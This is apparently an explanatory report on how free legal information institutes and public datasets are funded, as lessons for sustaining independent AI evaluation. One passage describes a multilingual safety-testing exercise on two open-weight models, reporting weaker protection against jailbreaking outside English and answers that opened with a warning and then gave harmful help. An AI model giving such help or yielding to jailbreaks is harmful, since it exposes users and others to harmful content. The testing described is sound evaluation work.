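# Building public infrastructure for independent AI evaluation: lessons from free legal information institutes

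## What legal information institutes are and what outside evaluators need

A legal information institute (LII) is a non-profit body that publishes law from several public sources online, free and without registration. Readers can look up statutes, court judgments and treaties without paying a commercial publisher or searching each court's website. Cornell Law School in the United States opened the first LII in 1992. Similar bodies now serve many other places, including Australia, Canada, Britain and Ireland, southern Africa and the Pacific islands. Several have run for more than two decades.

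Outside evaluators are people and organisations that test artificial intelligence (AI) models but are not part of the developers, the companies that train and release them. They need tests, software, computing power and access to the models, which few of them can supply alone. Developers control some of these, and short-lived grants pay for many of the others. The LIIs have three decades of experience in keeping a free service going under somewhat similar conditions.

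### Legal information institutes

The working definition of an LII comes from the Montreal Declaration on Free Access to Law, which a meeting of institutes adopted in 2002 and later meetings amended in 2003, 2004 and 2007. Under the Declaration, an LII:

- publishes public legal information over the internet, taking it from more than one public body;
- gives the public free and anonymous access to that information;
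- does not impede others from obtaining the same information at its source and publishing it themselves; and
- supports the Declaration's objectives.

"Public legal information" means material from public bodies that "have a duty to produce law and make it public". It covers legislation, case law and treaties, along with documents such as law reform reports.

The third condition is the hardest for governments to meet. Greenleaf (2010), in *The Global Development of Free Access to Legal Information*, explains that a state portal may offer every statute free of charge and still fall outside the movement if it keeps a monopoly on publishing them. The condition does not require an LII to share its own database, and many LIIs keep search engines from crawling their case law, partly for privacy.

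Before the web, no country had significant free access to computerised law. Government and private services both charged for it, and Daniel Poulin of LexUM, a laboratory at the University of Montreal, recalls publishers insisting that they could not charge less than a couple of hundred dollars an hour. Poulin writes in *Fifteen Years of Free Access to Law* that the pioneers wanted to serve people who needed the law and to prove the publishers wrong about the cost. The web made distribution very cheap. Two Cornell professors, Thomas Bruce and Peter Martin, started the first of these services, the Legal Information Institute. Its *Who we are* lists the opinions of the US Supreme Court since 1992 and the full United States Code among its early holdings. LexUM followed in 1993, and in 1995 Graham Greenleaf and Andrew Mowbray, legal academics at two Sydney universities, used a research grant to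 start the Australasian Legal Information Institute (AustLII).

AustLII set out to cover a whole country. It began with a handful of databases, including High Court decisions back to 1949 and the consolidated federal statutes. *Australasian law in 1,000 databases* (Mowbray, Chung and Greenleaf, 2024) reports that AustLII completed its first national collection in 1999, after four years' work. The collection covered the legislation and superior court decisions of all nine Australian jurisdictions. AustLII also gave each judgment a short citation that did not depend on any publisher. For example, "[1998] HCA 1" is the High Court of Australia's first decision of 1998. Software can recognise these citations and turn them into links. Australia's chief justices adopted a slightly altered version in 1997, and courts in many other common-law countries adopted the same standard.

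From 2000 the founders helped others set up similar institutes. AustLII lent its search engine to new institutes for Britain and Ireland, the Pacific islands, Hong Kong, southern Africa and New Zealand, and ran their servers from Sydney until local partners could take over. Greenleaf attributes these institutes' success mainly to local control and local resources. LexUM meanwhile built the Canadian Legal Information Institute (CanLII) with Canada's law societies. According to Lexum's *Free Access to Law*, eight initiatives signed the Declaration in 2002. The resulting Free Access to Law Movement had 30 members in April 2009, and ICLR's *Free Access to Law Movement* now puts the number above 60. AustLII, one of the larger institutes, has more than 1,000 databases and counted over 450 million page requests in 2024 (AustLII 2025).

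### The parts of an AI evaluation

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines AI evaluation as the empirical study of AI models and systems to establish their safety properties, capabilities and risks. Under its demanding standard for independence, evaluators choose their methods, interpret their results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat their tests, and they need an institution that lasts long enough to keep doing so.

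Evaluation infrastructure includes tests, which are sets of questions or tasks, each with a rule for scoring the answers. Software sends the questions to a model, then records and scores its answers. An evaluation suite is a maintained set of tests together with this software. Running a suite requires compute, meaning time on suitable processors, and access to the model. Black-box access lets an evaluator only send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access also exposes the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its internal activity. Interpretability tools, which inspect and alter what happens inside a model as it runs, require white-box access. The infrastructure also includes the staff who operate these resources and the agreements with developers, data owners and computing providers that keep them available.

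A joint exercise from early 2025 shows how the parts work together. Government bodies from eight countries and the European Union tested whether the safeguards in AI models work in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise from beginning to end.

The institutes first decided to ask whether safeguards hold across languages, whether refusals still help the user, and whether an AI model can reliably score the answers. They chose five kinds of harm: privacy violations, intellectual property violations, violent crime, non-violent crime and "jailbreaking", in which a user tries to trick a model out of its restrictions. The 699 English prompts came from three existing datasets. People and machines translated them into nine languages, including Cantonese and Telugu, producing over 6,000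 new prompts, and native speakers checked the translations. The institutes chose two open-weight models to test, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, whose developers have published the weights for download.

Singapore's institute then experimented with the settings, such as the maximum answer length, and ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit. A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Human annotators at the participating institutes also judged the answers, and their judgments overrode the model's when they disagreed.

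Safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, with results within roughly 10 to 15 percent of the English results for both models. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest. The AI judge showed promise as a first filter, but people still needed to check its judgments, especially when an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. The figures are indicative at best, since the testing covered only two models, with a single run per language and few annotators, and its main purpose was to improve the method.

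The institutes put the datasets and metrics on Moonshot for anyone to use. A newcomer could get the tests and software for free but would still need to find processors, models and people who read Kiswahili. The exercise had the same imbalance, with Singapore running the tests, writing the annotation guide and leading the analysis, while Kenya annotated and analysed the Kiswahili answers. Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to renew its access afterwards. Their records cannot show whether Kenya chose that role or had to accept it, but taking part did not give its institute the means to repeat the test.

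### Why shared resources run short

Economists call a good public when one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Judgments on an LII's website and published tests are both public goods. People benefit from such goods whether or not they pay, so many free ride, and the producer cannot recover what the good is worth.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put this into a simple model of AI tests. Let B stand for a test's validity, meaning how well its scores tell the leading models apart, and let V(B) be what that validity is worth to everyone. Investing an amount I in the test raises B at a cost C(I). A planner acting for society would choose I to maximise

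V(B) − C(I),

while a private producer, who captures only a fraction α of the value, maximises

αV(B) − C(I), with α between 0 and 1.

The producer stops investing once another dollar of cost would bring in less than a dollar of *captured* value, even if it would still bring society more than a dollar. If, hypothetically, new questions cost $100,000 and were worth $400,000 to researchers, regulators and buyers of AI, but the producer captured only a tenth of that value, it would gain $40,000 and so would not produce them. Esposito and Zhang assume that α is below one and do not measure it, so their model predicts underinvestment but does not estimate its size. They add that developers have a motive to produce tests on which their own models do well, so independent tests may be scarce even when tests are plentiful.

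The argument fits some parts of the infrastructure better than others. Copying software costs almost nothing, but an hour of processor time used for one evaluation can't be used for another. Developers can deny outsiders access to a model, and whoever holds a private test can withhold its questions. A free evaluation service would therefore have to ration some of what it offers, while an LII seldom needs to ration access to a judgment.

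Upkeep is a separate problem from building, and free riding makes it worse. Esposito and Zhang write the validity of a test in the next period as

B(next) = (1 − δ) × B(now) + A,

where δ is the share that wears away and A is what new investment adds. Validity wears away because models come to answer the easier questions correctly, and because questions leak into training data (contamination). If δ were 0.3 a year, a test that nobody renewed would keep about a third of its validity after three years. The money spent on building it would have bought a few useful years.

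| Part | Cost of building | Yearly upkeep | Does one use leave less for others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Writing, checking and translating questions | Replacing questions that have grown too easy or have leaked | No, though wide circulation can spoil a test |
| Testing software | Writing the code | Fixing faults and adapting to new models | No |
| Interpretability tools | Writing the code | Supporting new model designs | No, but running them uses compute |
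| Compute | Buying machines or arranging a supply | Power and replacements, or fresh rental | Yes |
| Model access | Negotiating terms | Renewing terms as developers release new models | Yes, where a developer caps usage |
| Staff and agreements | Hiring and drafting | Salaries, rent and renewals | Yes, since staff hours are limited |

LIIs have the same two kinds of cost, for building the service and for keeping it current. Greenleaf describes the constraint as "free to use, but not free to build." AustLII had to assemble its first national collection, and it now has to process over 35,000 new decisions every year. Poulin estimates that a new institute needs five to six years before its holdings are deep enough for legal research, and that its long-term survival depends on paying salaries and rent.

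The usual forms of funding suit the first kind of cost better. Project funding pays for a defined piece of work and ends with it, while core funding covers an organisation's standing costs and is not tied to a single project. Development agencies have launched free legal databases in poorer countries, including the World Bank's in Sri Lanka and Mongolia, but Greenleaf reports that such systems often become difficult to update once the initial funding ends.

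AI evaluation has a similar record so far. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found that all of them ran on time-limited resources. One of them, IrokoBench, relied on computing credits from five sources, each with its own application and expiry date. None of the twelve documented a standing service with dedicated compute, a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, although Kenya's institute had the last two. Twelve projects on one continent can't represent the whole field, and neither source asked funders about their motives. Still, both describe funding that is available to launch a project but not to maintain it.

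### The comparison as a question

The LIIs show that a free legal information service can outlive its first grant. It remains to be tested whether the same arrangements (charging users nothing, drawing on several supporters and leaving others free to build on the work) could keep tests, tools and model access available to outside evaluators for decades. The answer may differ for each part of the infrastructure, depending on who would pay for its upkeep, what would happen if the largest supporter left, and whether a supplier could cut the service off.

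The comparison could fail for three reasons. First, courts and legislatures have a duty to make the law public, but AI developers have no comparable general duty to open their models to outsiders and largely decide who gets access. Second, old tests lose value as models improve, whereas old cases remain useful enough that a court could still cite a 1920 Australian constitutional judgment in October 2023. Third, an LII does not judge the lawyers, universities and governments that fund it, but an evaluator that accepts a developer's money may have to publish unfavourable findings about that developer.

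## How legal information institutes are paid for

AustLII, the British and Irish Legal Information Institute (BAILII) and Canada's CanLII all serve wealthy common-law countries, publish similar material and charge readers nothing, but they are funded differently. AustLII asks many organisations for voluntary contributions, and BAILII relies mainly on donations from the legal profession. Canada's law societies, which regulate lawyers, fund CanLII from the annual fees that lawyers pay to practise. In 2025 BAILII's trustees warned that it could run out of money within a year, while British Columbia's law society agreed to raise its per-lawyer payment to CanLII by a quarter.

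### AustLII's contributors

In its first decade AustLII relied mostly on competitive grants for university research infrastructure, which paid for new collections and technology, according to the AustLII Foundation's *Response to the 2026 NCRIS Roadmap consultation survey* (2025). Researchers connected with AustLII have won over 30 major grants from the Australian Research Council since 1995, and 21 of their 26 applications to one of its collaborative schemes succeeded. From 2008 AustLII looked for a wider range of supporters. It set up the AustLII Foundation, a charitable company that runs the service and collects donations from lawyers, businesses, governments, universities and the public.

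AustLII's public *2025 Funding Sources* lists the amount from almost every contributor in 2024 and 2025. The 2024 entries add up to about A$2.14 million, excluding money for international projects and support from the University of Technology Sydney, which houses AustLII and puts A$150,000 a year towards salaries.

| Contributors in 2024 | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney-General's Department | A$875,000 | 41% |
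| Next four largest | A$231,950 | 11% |
| 38 others giving A$10,000 or more | A$706,859 | 33% |
| Everyone giving less than A$10,000 | A$327,996 | 15% |

The list names about 150 contributors, but one federal department supplied two-fifths of the money. A standard measure of concentration makes the imbalance easier to see. If s is each payer's share of the total, then

effective number of payers = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²).

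Ten payers giving equal amounts would score ten. AustLII's 2024 list scores about six because squaring gives so much weight to the department's share. Without the department, the list would score about 50. AustLII therefore has many small and medium-sized supporters and one very large one.

Many of the smaller contributors pay for something they use. The Fair Work Commission, an employment tribunal, helps pay to publish its own decisions. The Legal Practitioners' Liability Committee, which insures lawyers in Victoria, gave A$55,000 and considers AustLII "an invaluable risk management service" for those lawyers. Even Wolters Kluwer, a commercial legal publisher, contributes to LawCite, AustLII's free tool for finding later cases that cite an earlier one. Contributors with a practical reason to give are probably more dependable than those who give out of goodwill, though any of them can stop.

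The A$875,000 from the Attorney-General's Department is harder to explain, because the department is listed as giving only A$25,000 for 2025. AustLII says the department's money helps maintain the website and supports the government's own use of the databases, but doesn't explain the difference. The larger sum may have been a one-off grant or an advance payment for several years, or the department may have paid more in 2025 than the list shows.

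The 2025 figures are almost certainly incomplete. They total about A$1.08 million, including A$727,000 from universities and other academic bodies, more than twice what those bodies gave in 2024. Most of the legal profession is missing, including three large law firms that each gave A$30,000 in 2024, the Law Society of New South Wales, and nearly all the individual barristers. So many regular supporters are unlikely to have left at once.

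The named contributors with an amount for 2024 but none for 2025 gave A$661,000 in total in 2024. If they all gave the same again, the 2025 total would be about A$1.74 million, still about A$400,000 below 2024. Other supporters would then have made up roughly half of the A$850,000 drop in money from the department. The largest increase came from the College of Law, which trains lawyers and raised its contribution from A$25,000 to A$250,000.

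Some universities also seem to pay on a common scale. In 2025 Charles Darwin University's library gave AustLII A$9,690, La Trobe University and Queensland University of Technology each gave exactly four times that amount, and Monash University and the University of Sydney each gave exactly five times. These payments look more like subscriptions than separate gifts, although AustLII does not describe them that way.

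In March 2025 the AustLII Foundation told the Australian government that demands on the service had grown while its funding had "substantially decreased", and that the way it was funded had to change. It was then asking for support from the national research infrastructure programme, so it had a reason to stress its need. That support would return AustLII to the kind of funding it started with.

### BAILII's deficits

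BAILII works on a much smaller scale. Its *Report and financial statements For the year ended 31 December 2024* records a staff equivalent to 2.4 full-time employees, who added more than 30,000 judgments and tribunal decisions that year. Staff costs made up three-quarters of its spending. The University of London provides office space, room for servers and a network connection, and two companies, Sentral and Bytemark, supply the servers and hosting.

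In 2024 BAILII received £156,272 and spent £199,632, its fourth deficit in a row. The figures for earlier years come from BAILII's *Report and financial statements For the year ended 31 December 2022* (2022) and *Report and financial statements For the year ended 31 December 2023* (2023). Total income includes a little bank interest and, in 2024, a gift in kind worth £4,942, which BAILII also counted as spending.

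| Year | Donations | Charitable activities | Total income | Spending | Reserves at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £137,161 | £50,000 | £187,172 | £232,577 | £179,347 |
| 2022 | £126,669 | £68,847 | £195,626 | £223,649 | £151,324 |
| 2023 | £112,781 | £62,680 | £176,546 | £195,890 | £131,980 |
| 2024 | £149,725 | £0 | £156,272 | £199,632 | £88,620 |

BAILII's trustees aim to keep about £144,000 in reserve, enough for nine months. At the 2024 rate of spending, the £88,620 that remained would last a little over five months, or about three if BAILII did not use the £36,065 it had set aside for redundancy payments.

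BAILII's donations rose by a third in 2024, but its income from "charitable activities", the money a charity earns by providing its services, fell from £62,680 to nothing. This category includes payments under contracts, such as the one BAILII used to have with the Ministry of Justice. The Charity Commission's public record, *British and Irish Legal Information Institute*, shows £50,000 from government contracts in both 2020 and 2021, £41,670 in 2022 (almost exactly ten months' worth at the old rate) and none after that.

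BAILII lost a regular £50,000 a year when this contract ended, but that does not explain the fall between 2023 and 2024, because the contract had already stopped. BAILII does not itemise the £62,680 it earned in 2023. One possible source is the Scottish Government, which BAILII thanks as a donor for 2023 but not for 2024 or 2025. However, BAILII may have recorded that money as a donation rather than as earnings, and it publishes only size bands for its donors.

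BAILII's deficits also began before the contract ended. In 2021 it received the full £50,000 from the government and still spent £45,405 more than its income. Donations then fell for two years. The contract still mattered a great deal, since an extra £50,000 in 2024 would have turned that year's deficit into a surplus of £6,640.

The trustees had responded by cutting costs. In 2022 they reduced the executive director's post to four days a week, and when the chief executive retired at the end of that year, the executive director took over those duties. The part-time project officer, in post since 2004, left in August 2023, and BAILII did not fill the vacancy. Spending fell by 12 percent in 2023. BAILII then had three employees, most of them part-time, and it would be difficult to save more without reducing the service.

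In July 2025 BAILII's trustees acknowledged a "material uncertainty" about its ability to continue, meaning a doubt serious enough that the accounts had to disclose it. They saw a risk that reserves would run out within twelve months. At the 2024 rate of loss, the money not set aside for redundancies would have lasted until about March 2026. The trustees still expected BAILII to carry on. They planned to look for more regular donors and run two campaigns aimed at users, and to cut staff if these failed. The chair also began receiving financial reports every two weeks.

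By late 2026 BAILII was still online and publishing, and it was asking visitors for £25 each to mark its 25th anniversary. Closing a deficit as large as the one in 2024 would take about 1,735 such gifts a year. BAILII thanked 28 donors by name in 2023, 33 in 2024 and 45 in 2025, and the newcomers included several large law firms. The latest accounts on the Charity Commission's register cover 2024, so it is unclear whether the new donors have ended the deficits.

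BAILII had been in similar trouble before. New Law Journal's *Funding BAILII* (2011) reported annual costs of about £160,000 and an uncertain future. The courts service then gave about £35,000 a year, and the Bar Council and the four Inns of Court, barristers' professional bodies, together gave £30,000. Practice Source, a legal research site, also listed £30,000 from the Law Society Charity and £20,000 from the Society for Computers and Law. These regular supporters covered more than two-thirds of BAILII's costs.

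Joe Ury, then BAILII's chief executive, said the shortfall would disappear if a quarter of its weekly users gave £5 a year. BAILII had 32,275 weekly users, so this would have raised about £40,000. BAILII makes much the same request in its 2026 appeal. Of its regular supporters in 2011, only the Bar Council and the Inns of Court still appear among the donors for 2023 to 2025.

### The state becomes a publisher

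BAILII lost its government contract as the state began publishing judgments itself. The Ministry of Justice had a five-year contract with BAILII, then renewed it for one year, according to the Rightsnet forum thread *BAILII gets MoJ lifeline / Has bargain BAILII had its day?*. On 19 April 2022, the National Archives, which keeps the British government's records, became the official publisher of court judgments and opened a free database called Find Case Law.

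The new service, Find Case Law, started with about 50,000 judgments from BAILII, going back to 2003. Hoadley, Conroy and Nemsic (2023), in *Mission Possible! Free Access to Case Law and The National Archives*, trace the project to a 2019 report in which Natalie Byrom called for free and comprehensive access to judgments in a form that computers can process. They describe the service as the first in the common-law world to provide judgments through a centralised and fully state-funded system. Its developers built the first version in 13 weeks.

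BAILII helped to fill the database during 2022 and obtained a licence to republish everything on it. It lost the fee, but it could still offer the same new judgments as the National Archives, along with its older cases and material from Scotland, Ireland and elsewhere. In its accounts for 2022, BAILII said that staff cuts would help it withstand pressures including "competition in the free-legal-resources marketplace".

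Visits to BAILII rose after the state launched its own service, Find Case Law. There were 15.0 million visits in 2021, the last full year before the launch, 18.5 million in 2022, 19.6 million in 2023 and 30.9 million in 2024. Automated copying may account for part of the recent growth, but there is no sign of a fall in use.

Hoadley and colleagues nevertheless argue that the state should guarantee and pay for public access to judgments. One of their reasons is that BAILII's small budget limited what it could publish. They cite a comparison of 5,408 Administrative Court judgments from 2015 to 2020 that were all available on a commercial database. BAILII had only 55 percent of them. The missing judgments were generally given orally at the end of a hearing. Somebody has to buy a transcript before such a judgment can appear anywhere. Commercial publishers have annual contracts with the transcription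 companies, but BAILII could not afford one.

A free service can survive on donations and still have large gaps that its readers may not notice. State funding did not close the gap in oral judgments either, at least at first. Hoadley and colleagues found that the state-funded Find Case Law broadly followed BAILII's existing coverage, leaving most oral judgments to the commercial publishers. Whoever funds a service, someone still has to decide to spend money on the expensive material.

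### CanLII's levy

Every provincial and territorial law society in Canada has committed to funding CanLII, which began as a project of the Federation of Law Societies of Canada, the national body for the country's legal regulators. The societies raise the money through a compulsory levy on practising lawyers, so CanLII does not have to ask its users for donations.

The Law Society of British Columbia's *Overview of 2026 fees* describes how the society sets its funding for CanLII. Each year, CanLII and other outside bodies submit funding proposals to the society's finance and audit committee, which recommends an amount per lawyer. The governing board then votes on the recommendation. In September 2025, it approved C$50 per lawyer for CanLII in 2026, up from C$40.

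The society expected to have the equivalent of 15,324 full-time practising lawyers. At C$50 each they would bring in

15,324 × C$50 = C$766,200,

which is close to the C$769,000 that the society budgeted as its share of CanLII's costs. At the old rate the same lawyers would have paid C$612,960, so the increase is worth about C$153,000 a year. It goes towards the running costs of a search tool that uses generative AI to answer questions about the law.

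An individual lawyer pays little for CanLII, which receives about 2 percent of the 2026 full practice fee of C$2,536. The province's courthouse libraries, which have 31 locations, receive C$222 per lawyer.

The Law Society of British Columbia describes CanLII's purpose as making Canadian law accessible for free. That fits the society's legal duty to protect the public interest in the administration of justice, which helps to explain why a law society would agree to charge its members for CanLII. The charge also makes financial sense for members, who pay about a quarter as much for a year of CanLII as publishers once charged for an hour of computerised research.

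The levy also prevents free riding among lawyers, which BAILII cannot do. BAILII's *Appeal for Funds* cites a 2018 survey in which all the barristers and solicitors who responded used the site, most of them every day. But only a few dozen firms, chambers and professional bodies appear on BAILII's list of donors. If a group of lawyers as large as British Columbia's shared BAILII's 2024 spending equally, each would pay about £13.

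Under a levy, CanLII loses little when any one lawyer leaves, but it depends on a small number of law societies, each of which can reconsider the amount every year. British Columbia's society had budgeted for a deficit of C$1.57 million in 2025, its income had stopped growing, and its 2026 practice fee increase was the first in more than six years. CanLII still received two-thirds of the C$15 per lawyer that the society added for outside bodies. A society under greater pressure might spend its lawyers' compulsory payments on something else.

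### What makes an institute secure

All three of these institutes serve rich countries, so national wealth cannot explain the differences between them. Wealth probably matters more in poorer countries, but the failures and successes Greenleaf describes there suggest that an institute also needs a lasting source of support within its own country.

Between 2020 and 2024, BAILII's page views rose by 88 percent, from 79 million to 148 million, while its income fell by 35 percent. Because readers of a free service do not pay, heavier use brings in money only if it helps the service persuade funders. BAILII has struggled to raise enough money to operate, even though it costs far less to run than AustLII.

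Losing government funding is a greater danger to an institute's finances than competition from a government publisher, which had a real but limited effect on BAILII. When the National Archives took on its new role, BAILII lost a contract worth 27 percent of its income in 2021. The new service did not take away BAILII's readers, and donations had begun to shrink by the end of 2022, before most users could have had much experience of it. Governments can also be an institute's main supporter, as the Attorney-General's Department was for AustLII in 2024.

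The clearest difference lies in how easily the payers can leave and whether income can follow costs.

| | AustLII | BAILII | CanLII in British Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of money | Voluntary contributions | Donations, and a government contract until 2022 | Levy on practising lawyers |
| Largest known payer | Attorney-General's Department, 41% of listed 2024 contributions | Ministry of Justice, 27% of 2021 income | The law society, which collects about C$50 from each lawyer |
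| Who can stop paying | Any contributor | Any donor | The law society, but no lawyer in practice |
| Response to higher costs | Ask contributors for more | Appeal to users and cut staff hours | Ask the society to raise the levy |

When a new search tool raised CanLII's running costs, British Columbia's law society increased the charge for all its members at once, whereas AustLII and BAILII have to persuade their supporters one at a time. A compulsory payment spread over thousands of users is harder to lose than a large voluntary payment from one of them. This comparison covers only three institutes and one of CanLII's funders, and a few years of accounts cannot show how a levy would hold up in a long downturn.

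Having many donors helps only if the others could together replace the largest donor's contribution. AustLII's other contributors gave A$1.27 million in 2024, so without the department's money the service would have kept more than half its listed income but would have had to find another A$875,000 or shrink. A long list of supporters can hide this dependence, so a funder assessing an institute's finances should look at the amounts as well as the names.

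The University of Technology Sydney and the University of London also support their institutes in kind, with space and services that would otherwise cost money. Most of this help does not appear in the totals above. BAILII's stated budget of about £225,000 a year also leaves out replacing computer hardware, and by the end of 2021 its office equipment had no remaining value in its accounts. If a host university withdrew its support, or several machines failed in the same year, the institute would face costs that its normal budget does not cover.

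Reserves can give an institute time to deal with such losses. At the end of 2020 BAILII held £224,752, about a year's spending. Over the next four years it used £136,132 of this to cover deficits, which kept the site running through the loss of the government contract and gave the trustees time to find new donors.

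## Keeping public datasets alive

BAILII's reserves gave its trustees four years to look for new donors. Some public datasets with far more users have had much less time. In April 2025, security staff around the world learned that US government funding for the main list of software flaws was due to end the next day.

That list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each publicly known flaw its own number and depends on one government contract. Other widely used datasets are funded differently. Public agencies in several countries fund the Protein Data Bank, an archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large biological molecules. The Arabidopsis Information Resource (TAIR), a database on the genes of a small plant that thousands of biologists study, charges subscription fees. arXiv, where researchers post papers before journal review, relies on university membership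 fees, foundation money and help from a host university.

### The Protein Data Bank's many payers

The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven molecular structures and now holds more than 230,000. Scientists who work out a molecule's structure send it to the bank, where trained curators check it and release it for free. Four centres share the work. The largest is in the United States, and there are others in Britain (serving Europe) and Japan. A small US centre handles data from nuclear magnetic resonance, one way of measuring structures.

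Rutgers University's *As the Protein Data Bank Thrives, Its Funding Is Renewed* puts federal funding for the main US centre at $34.3 million for 2019 to 2023 and $49.4 million through 2028. If the new money covers five years, yearly funding has risen from about $6.9 million to $9.9 million. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the Department of Energy and three of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) jointly provide this funding. The whole data bank costs more, because the European and Japanese centres have their own funders.

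The centres' grants also run out at different times. *2017 wwPDB AC Meeting* (Burley and Kurisu, 2017) listed end dates of December 2018 for the main US centre, March 2019 for the small one, January 2020 for Europe and March 2022 for Japan. Every centre had to compete for renewal, so any funder could have refused. But the directors knew the dates well in advance, and no single refusal would have cut off all the money.

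The US centre's five payers are less independent of one another than they look, since Congress sets all their budgets. For 2026, the White House asked for a 56.9 percent cut to the NSF, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*, and a 40 percent cut to the NIH, according to *FY2026 Science Budget Signed* (Klein, 2026). Congress refused, and the NSF's budget fell by only 3.4 percent. If both cuts had passed, they would have hit four of the five payers in the same year.

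The European and Japanese centres offer better protection. Under the charter the partners signed in 2013 (wwPDB, 2013), every centre distributes an identical copy of the archive, and one keeps the master copy. If a centre can no longer do its job, the partners must reach a new agreement at their yearly meeting, and one or more of the others must take on its particular responsibilities. The charter stays in force even if a member closes.

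This doesn't name a successor in advance, but it leaves several plausible ones. *RCSB Protein Data Bank* (Burley, Berman and colleagues, 2017) describes how the centres receive and check new structures with the same software, and can redirect deposits to the United States if a site elsewhere fails. Staff would be harder to replace. For the year from October 2017, the partners committed about 31 full-time-equivalent staff to their joint work, including 14.8 from the main US centre. If that centre had closed, the data would have stayed online, but the partners would have had roughly half the staff needed to keep the archive growing.

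The partnership has already survived one change of host. The University of Wisconsin-Madison ran the small US centre when the partners signed the 2013 charter, but the University of Connecticut had taken over by the time a new charter replaced it (wwPDB, 2021).

### TAIR's subscriptions

The NSF funded TAIR from 1999 until the grant money ended in 2013. The remaining staff founded a non-profit company, Phoenix Bioinformatics, and began charging the institutions whose researchers used the database. The University of California was an early customer, and its *Purchase Agreement* (UC Davis, 2014) covers three years from April 2014.

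One year after the switch, TAIR was covering its own costs, according to its staff's account, which is reproduced in Database Commons, a catalogue of biological databases. A decade later, Phoenix Bioinformatics' *Celebrating 25 years of The Arabidopsis Information Resource* (2024) reported that TAIR was adding data every week, had rebuilt its website and was leading a project to revise the description of the plant's genome. The staff published another account of recent updates in April 2026.

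TAIR now depends on subscriptions from many institutions, each of which decides separately whether to renew when its term ends. If one leaves, the others go on paying, so the risk is a slow decline in subscriptions. A three-year term gives managers time to see that decline coming and respond.

Critics object that subscriptions save a resource by closing it, and TAIR's experience partly supports them. University researchers need a subscription for regular use, although visitors can read a limited number of pages without one. Subscribers get new data first, and TAIR releases it to everyone about a year later. A biologist at a university that doesn't subscribe can therefore still get most of what TAIR has compiled, but has to wait for the newest data.

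TAIR would have closed without subscriptions, so the fair comparison is with a database that gets no updates at all. Its income has evidently covered its costs for more than ten years. The effect on readers is less clear, because a database can earn enough from subscribers even if occasional visitors give up when they reach the page limit. Phoenix Bioinformatics calls the change a success, but it is judging its own business.

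Other services would find this compromise harder to copy. A page limit requires the website to tell readers apart, so an LII, whose readers must be able to stay anonymous, could not adopt one. Delayed release would work poorly for AI tests. A year-old description of a gene is usually still correct, but tests become outdated faster, so non-subscribers would get the least useful part of the collection.

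### arXiv leaves its host

The physicist Paul Ginsparg started arXiv in 1991 and brought it to Cornell University ten years later. It received about 3,000 papers a month in 2001 and more than 30,000 in March 2026. In the year to June 2025 it spent $6.7 million, about half of it on staff, and took in $6.4 million.

| Source of arXiv's income, year to June 2025 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grants from foundations and US agencies | $3,672,058 | 57% |
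| Gifts and membership fees | $1,664,402 | 26% |
| Cornell, in kind | $819,246 | 13% |
| Other | $252,406 | 4% |

Cornell's share was larger than the table shows, because it also covered the deficit of $297,370. Together with its in-kind support, that came to about a sixth of arXiv's costs. Greg Morrisett, the Cornell dean who oversaw arXiv, told Physics Today (2026) that the university could not keep doing this because it was tightening its own budget amid federal funding cuts.

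Membership could not fill the gap alone. Institutions choose whether to join, and arXiv's *Membership* page sets the fee by how many papers their researchers submit. The 100 largest contributors pay $5,000 a year, the next 400 pay $2,500 and the rest pay $1,000. Those rates came with a guarantee only until 2024 and may since have changed. If all of the top 500 joined at these prices, they would bring in

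(100 × $5,000) + (400 × $2,500) = $1.5 million,

or less than a quarter of arXiv's spending in 2025. A library that pays nothing can still read and submit everything, so arXiv has little room to raise its prices.

Staying at Cornell also discouraged donors. Morrisett said some organisations, especially in Europe and Asia, were reluctant to send a cheque to an American university and hope the money reached arXiv. On 1 July 2026 arXiv became an independent non-profit company. The main preprint servers for biology and medicine, bioRxiv and medRxiv, had left their host in 2025 for similar reasons, according to Science (2026).

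In September 2026 arXiv announced $17.2 million from Simons Foundation International, the trading firm XTX Markets and the Siegel Family Endowment (Boboris (2026)). The money covers three to five years, or between $3.4 million and $5.7 million a year. arXiv had budgeted $8.8 million for its last year at Cornell, so it still needs money from its members and other grants. Ivan Oransky, an adviser to the Simons Foundation, told Physics Today in May that arXiv had raised enough for its first three years. However, several large commitments may come up for renewal at around the same time.

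arXiv has also had to think again about copies. Volunteer institutions once ran read-only mirrors of the site so that distant readers could load papers faster. Better networks made these unnecessary, and arXiv closed the last of them in September 2024. About a year later the TIB, Germany's national library of science and technology, decided to make a backup of its own. Universitätsbibliothek TUHH's *#OAWeek2025* (2025) explains that the library was preparing for a forced closure of arXiv, given the pressure on academic freedom in the United States.

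The TIB began this on its own initiative as a precaution. In February 2026 arXiv signed formal agreements with the library and with Portico, a non-profit preservation service. Each keeps a "dark" copy, which readers can use only if arXiv can no longer provide the papers itself. The agreements protect the three million papers already on the site but don't supply the staff and software to handle tens of thousands of new ones each month.

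### One contract for the list of software flaws

The CVE list has numbered software flaws since 1999 so that a software company, a customer and a security team can be sure they are talking about the same one. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains the list under a contract with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

The yearly cost is uncertain. CADE's *CISA extends MITRE's CVE program for 11 months* gives the contract's total value as $57.8 million, and Energy Central's *The good news is CISA will probably keep paying* refers to a $40 million contract, but neither figure is annual.

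On 15 April 2025 a letter from a MITRE vice-president to the programme's board leaked, as CPO Magazine reported, and MITRE confirmed that government funding would lapse the next day. Security companies reacted with alarm. Late that night CISA used an option in the contract to extend it by 11 months, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). CISA's own delay had caused the crisis, and it could use the option without anyone else's consent.

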